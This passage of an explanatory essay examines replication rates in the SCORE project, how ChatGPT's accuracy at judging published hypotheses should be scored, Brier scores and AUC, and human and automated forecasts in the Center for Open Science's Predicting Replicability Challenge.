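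A replication succeeded if it gave a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. This happened for 151 claims, while 98 showed no significant effect and 24 showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Some papers supplied several claims, and counting each paper once lowers the success rate from 55.1 to 49.3 per cent.

In business, which here combines marketing with management and organisational behaviour, 17 of 36 papers (47.2 per cent) replicated. With only 36 papers, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 31 to 64 per cent, and the six disciplines did not differ significantly. The results therefore give no good reason to trust business findings more or less than those in psychology or economics.

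Tyner and colleagues first chose papers at random, but each replication then needed a team with the right skills and enough money. Of 1,500 eligible papers, teams started work on 198 and finished 164. Teams were probably less likely to repeat expensive studies, and nobody knows whether the findings of those studies are more or less reliable than those of other studies.

The replications had a median sample of 545 and a median power of 99.6 per cent to detect an effect as large as the original paper reported. But the original papers usually overstated the effect. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. A replication with the median sample would detect a correlation of 0.10 only about two times in three, so some of the failed replications were probably testing real effects that were smaller than first reported.

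The success rate also depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions, which gave rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. The highest rate comes from pooling the original and new data, which makes success more likely because every original result was positive. The lowest comes from asking whether the original estimate fell within the replication's margin of error.

A finding can change when different people analyse the same data. In another part of SCORE, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 74 per cent of the analyses reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite. Some of the "true" and "false" labels in the ChatGPT study may also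 depend on who analysed the data.

### How a perfect judge would score

Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that published findings may be wrong, but they do not estimate how much this could affect their scores. A rough calculation suggests that the effect could be large.

In a sample of 100 hypotheses, 80 might be supported, which is within the range that the published accuracy figures allow. If 55 per cent of the supported hypotheses were true and all the unsupported ones were false, a judge who knew the truth would answer "true" to 44 hypotheses and "false" to 56. She would agree with the papers on those 44 and on the 20 unsupported hypotheses, or 64 per cent of the sample. Cicek and colleagues would mark her wrong on the other 36, which were supported but false.

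Always answering "true" would score 80 per cent. Cicek and colleagues adjusted ChatGPT's score for guessing, and the same adjustment would lower the perfect judge's score to 28 per cent, below ChatGPT's 60 per cent.

The result depends on several assumptions. SCORE's papers are older than the articles in the ChatGPT study and come from a wider range of fields, and journals have tightened their rules since then. The base rate could also be higher than 80 per cent. Tyner and colleagues estimate that 89.6 per cent of all claims in 200 of the SCORE papers were significant. At that base rate, the perfect judge would match the papers only 60 per cent of the time.

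The assumption that every unsupported hypothesis is false is almost certainly wrong, because small studies often miss real effects. The table shows how the judge's agreement with the papers changes under other assumptions, keeping the share of supported hypotheses at 80 per cent.

| Supported hypotheses that are true | No unsupported hypothesis is true | A quarter are true | Half are true |
|---|---|---|---|
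| 55% | 64% | 59% | 54% |
| 75% | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| 90% | 92% | 87% | 82% |

If three-quarters of the supported hypotheses are true, the perfect judge can at best do as well as someone who always answers "true". She does clearly better only if published findings are much more reliable than SCORE's replication rate suggests.

A claim that fails to replicate may still be true. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) consider a finding in experimental economics that only just reached significance, with a P value of 0.05. Before any replication, they put the chance that the real effect is close to zero at 16 per cent. A successful replication of the same size lowers that to 2 per cent, but a failed one raises it only to 21 per cent.

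We learn little when a finding that only just reached significance fails to replicate, because failure was likely anyway. Vu and Faridani estimate that a same-sized replication of such a finding succeeds only a quarter of the time in experimental economics, and less often in the other two fields they examined. Often the real effect is small and the first sample happened to exaggerate it, which a second sample seldom does to the same degree.

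Their estimates for social science experiments published in Nature and Science are much more pessimistic. An effect reported there with a P value of 0.05 has a 76 per cent chance of being close to zero before any replication, and an 82 per cent chance after a failed one. Each set of estimates comes from about 20 experiments, so neither is precise. SCORE's replications usually had larger samples than the originals, which makes their failures more informative than those in this calculation.

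The share of supported hypotheses that are true also depends on what "true" means. If it means that there is some effect in the predicted direction, more than 55 per cent may well be true. If the effect also has to be as large as the paper reported, the share is probably lower, since the effect was smaller in the replication for about 80 per cent of papers. Even a successful replication doesn't prove that a hypothesis is true because, as Tyner and colleagues point out, it can repeat a flaw in the original, such as a poor measure, and get the same misleading result.

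### Scoring a probability

Forecasters of replications usually give a probability instead of answering "true" or "false". The Brier score measures how far those probabilities are from what happened. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) gives the formula:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the forecast, and *y* is 1 if the finding replicated and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, regardless of which findings replicate.

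The table shows invented forecasts for four findings about advertising.

| Finding | Forecast | Replicated? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| B | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |
| C | 0.5 | Yes | 0.25 |
| D | 0.3 | No | 0.09 |

The average is 0.185, so this forecaster did better than a constant 0.5.

The area under the curve, or AUC, measures only the ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen finding that replicated received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that did not. (The curve plots the share of replicable findings accepted against the share of the others wrongly accepted, as the cut-off for acceptance changes.) A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. In the example, the forecaster ranked three of the four pairs correctly, reversing only B and C, so the AUC is 0.75.

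A forecaster can do well on AUC and badly on the Brier score. If every forecast in the table were half as large, the ranking would be the same and the AUC would still be 0.75. But the Brier score would rise to 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 0.5 every time.

When the only answers are "true" and "false", the AUC equals balanced accuracy. For base rates between 76 and 90 per cent, ChatGPT's 2025 answers therefore had an AUC of about 0.52 to 0.58 for predicting what the papers reported.

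### Forecasts by experts and machines

SCORE tested two ways of collecting human forecasts. In Replication Markets, participants traded assets whose value depended on whether a finding replicated, and the organisers read the prices as probabilities. In the repliCATS project, groups discussed the claims in a structured way, and a formula combined their forecasts.

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares these forecasts with the results of 37 replications. Both methods had a median AUC of 0.76. The markets classified 73 per cent of findings correctly and the discussion groups 68 per cent. The press release from the Center for Open Science, a US non-profit that coordinated the replications, gives 78 and 76 per cent, using each method's best-performing metric. With only 37 replications, luck alone could move the accuracy by 14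 or 15 percentage points in either direction. However, The New York Times (2026) reported that experts were also right about three-quarters of the time on 132 replications.

Three automated systems did worse. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the systems matched the overall pattern of experts' judgements modestly well but could not tell replicable claims from the rest. The researchers had designed the systems to predict what experts would say, and had only a limited set of replication results. A system built this way can learn that experts are often doubtful without learning which findings they are right to doubt.

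These systems used methods such as simulated markets and networks of linked facts, so their failure is weak evidence about current chatbots. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told The New York Times that AI was "picking up some kind of signal" but was not accurate enough to use alone.

A much simpler method does about as well as experts. Vu and Faridani forecast 70 replications from earlier projects using the original P values, the planned size of the replications and a statistical model of each field. Their Brier score was 0.216, against 0.220 for prediction markets in which academics traded. The markets did better on social science and worse on economics. Much of what experts know about whether a finding will replicate seems to be available from its P value.

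In the ChatGPT study, the question was whether a result was significant, so a P value would have revealed the answer. But it is legitimate evidence for predicting whether a finding will replicate. A manager who asks a chatbot about published research would do well to include the P value and sample size with the claim.

### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

In 2025 the Center for Open Science ran a competition open to anyone with an automated method for predicting replication. Teams received a list of published claims and scored each from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to replicate. The Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) gives examples of the information they received. One claim was that people who perceived more conflict between their goals felt more pressed for time. The teams also saw the size of the effect and its P value, 0.006.

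A team could start its forecast from that P value alone. By Vu and Faridani's estimates for psychology, a same-sized replication of a finding with that P value would succeed about four times in ten, and a larger one would succeed more often. The team could then adjust its forecast for anything else it noticed, such as how the researchers measured time pressure.

Teams could use any automated method, including language models, AI agents and conventional machine learning. They could train their systems on several hundred earlier replication results and consult the original papers. Each team could submit up to three sets of scores per round, and only the best set counted, so the results look slightly better than they would if each team had made a single attempt.

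The table combines the centre's reports with median figures from the preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, which covers the first two rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims tested | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Median AUC | 0.53 | 0.66 | Not reported |
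| Median accuracy | 51% | 63% | Not reported |
| Gap in replication rate between the highest- and lowest-rated fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

In the first round, every team did better than random numbers, which would score about 0.33 on average, but none did better than answering 0.5 for every claim. About half of the claims replicated, whether the teams had rated them high or low.

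The teams' predictions were much better in the second round. Of the claims they rated most likely to replicate, 78 per cent did, compared with 33 per cent of those they rated least likely. Median accuracy was 63 per cent, 8 percentage points higher than predicting that every claim would replicate. The teams could now train on the outcomes of the first round, and seven of the 15 teams were new, but the published results do not separate the effects of these two changes.

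An AUC of 0.66 is below the experts' 0.76, although the two figures come from different sets of claims. According to the preprint, the best models match or outperform earlier efforts, depending on the comparison. The Center for Open Science wants models to consistently score below 0.20 before anyone treats automated prediction as a practical way to evaluate research.

The third round used claims from a separate project on health behaviour. Only eight of the 15 teams beat 0.25. The teams could still tell stronger claims from weaker ones: 61 per cent of the fifth they rated highest replicated, compared with 29 per cent of the fifth they rated lowest. But their most confident predictions were wrong too often. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams may have expected a success rate like that of the earlier rounds, which would have been about 10 percentage points too high.

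That can explain only a little of the decline. If otherwise well-calibrated forecasts are all 10 points too high, the Brier score rises by 0.01 (0.1 squared). This could push a borderline team above 0.25, but it cannot explain why several teams scored much worse. The move from SCORE's mixture of fields to health behaviour may have mattered more. Chance may have too, since a fifth of 41 claims is only about eight.

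The centre's reports on the three rounds do not break down the results by method. The improvement therefore shows that automated forecasting can detect a real signal, but not that someone could get the same forecasts by asking ChatGPT.

### What a replication forecast measures

SCORE's claims were all statistically significant the first time, so the easiest way to score well on the 719 hypotheses would not work well in the competition. Somebody who answers "true" to everything that sounds like a published finding would be right only about half the time. Remembering the original papers was not much help either, because the replication results were not yet public when the first round took place. A model that remembered a paper would know only that its finding had been significant.

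The two tasks also require different knowledge. Knowing which hypotheses researchers tend to support helps in predicting what a paper reported, whereas predicting a replication is easier with knowledge of which supported hypotheses rest on weak evidence, such as a small sample and a P value just below 0.05. Because the teams gave probabilities, even mild doubt about a finding could improve their score.

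ChatGPT did worst on unsupported hypotheses, but the competition did not include any because SCORE did not repeat studies that had found no effect. The competition's results therefore cannot show whether a model recognises ideas that really don't work, or how many of the "false" labels in the ChatGPT study would survive a second test.

Both tasks also score forecasts by whether a particular study found a statistically significant result, so a forecaster who correctly predicts a small effect can lose points if the study fails to detect it.

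A manager deciding whether to pay for an emotional advertisement needs to know whether the effect will recur among her own customers. Under the assumptions behind the 64 per cent figure, 44 per cent of the hypotheses are true. If ChatGPT is no better at recognising true hypotheses among the supported ones, an answer of "true" raises the chance that a hypothesis is true from 44 to 45 per cent.
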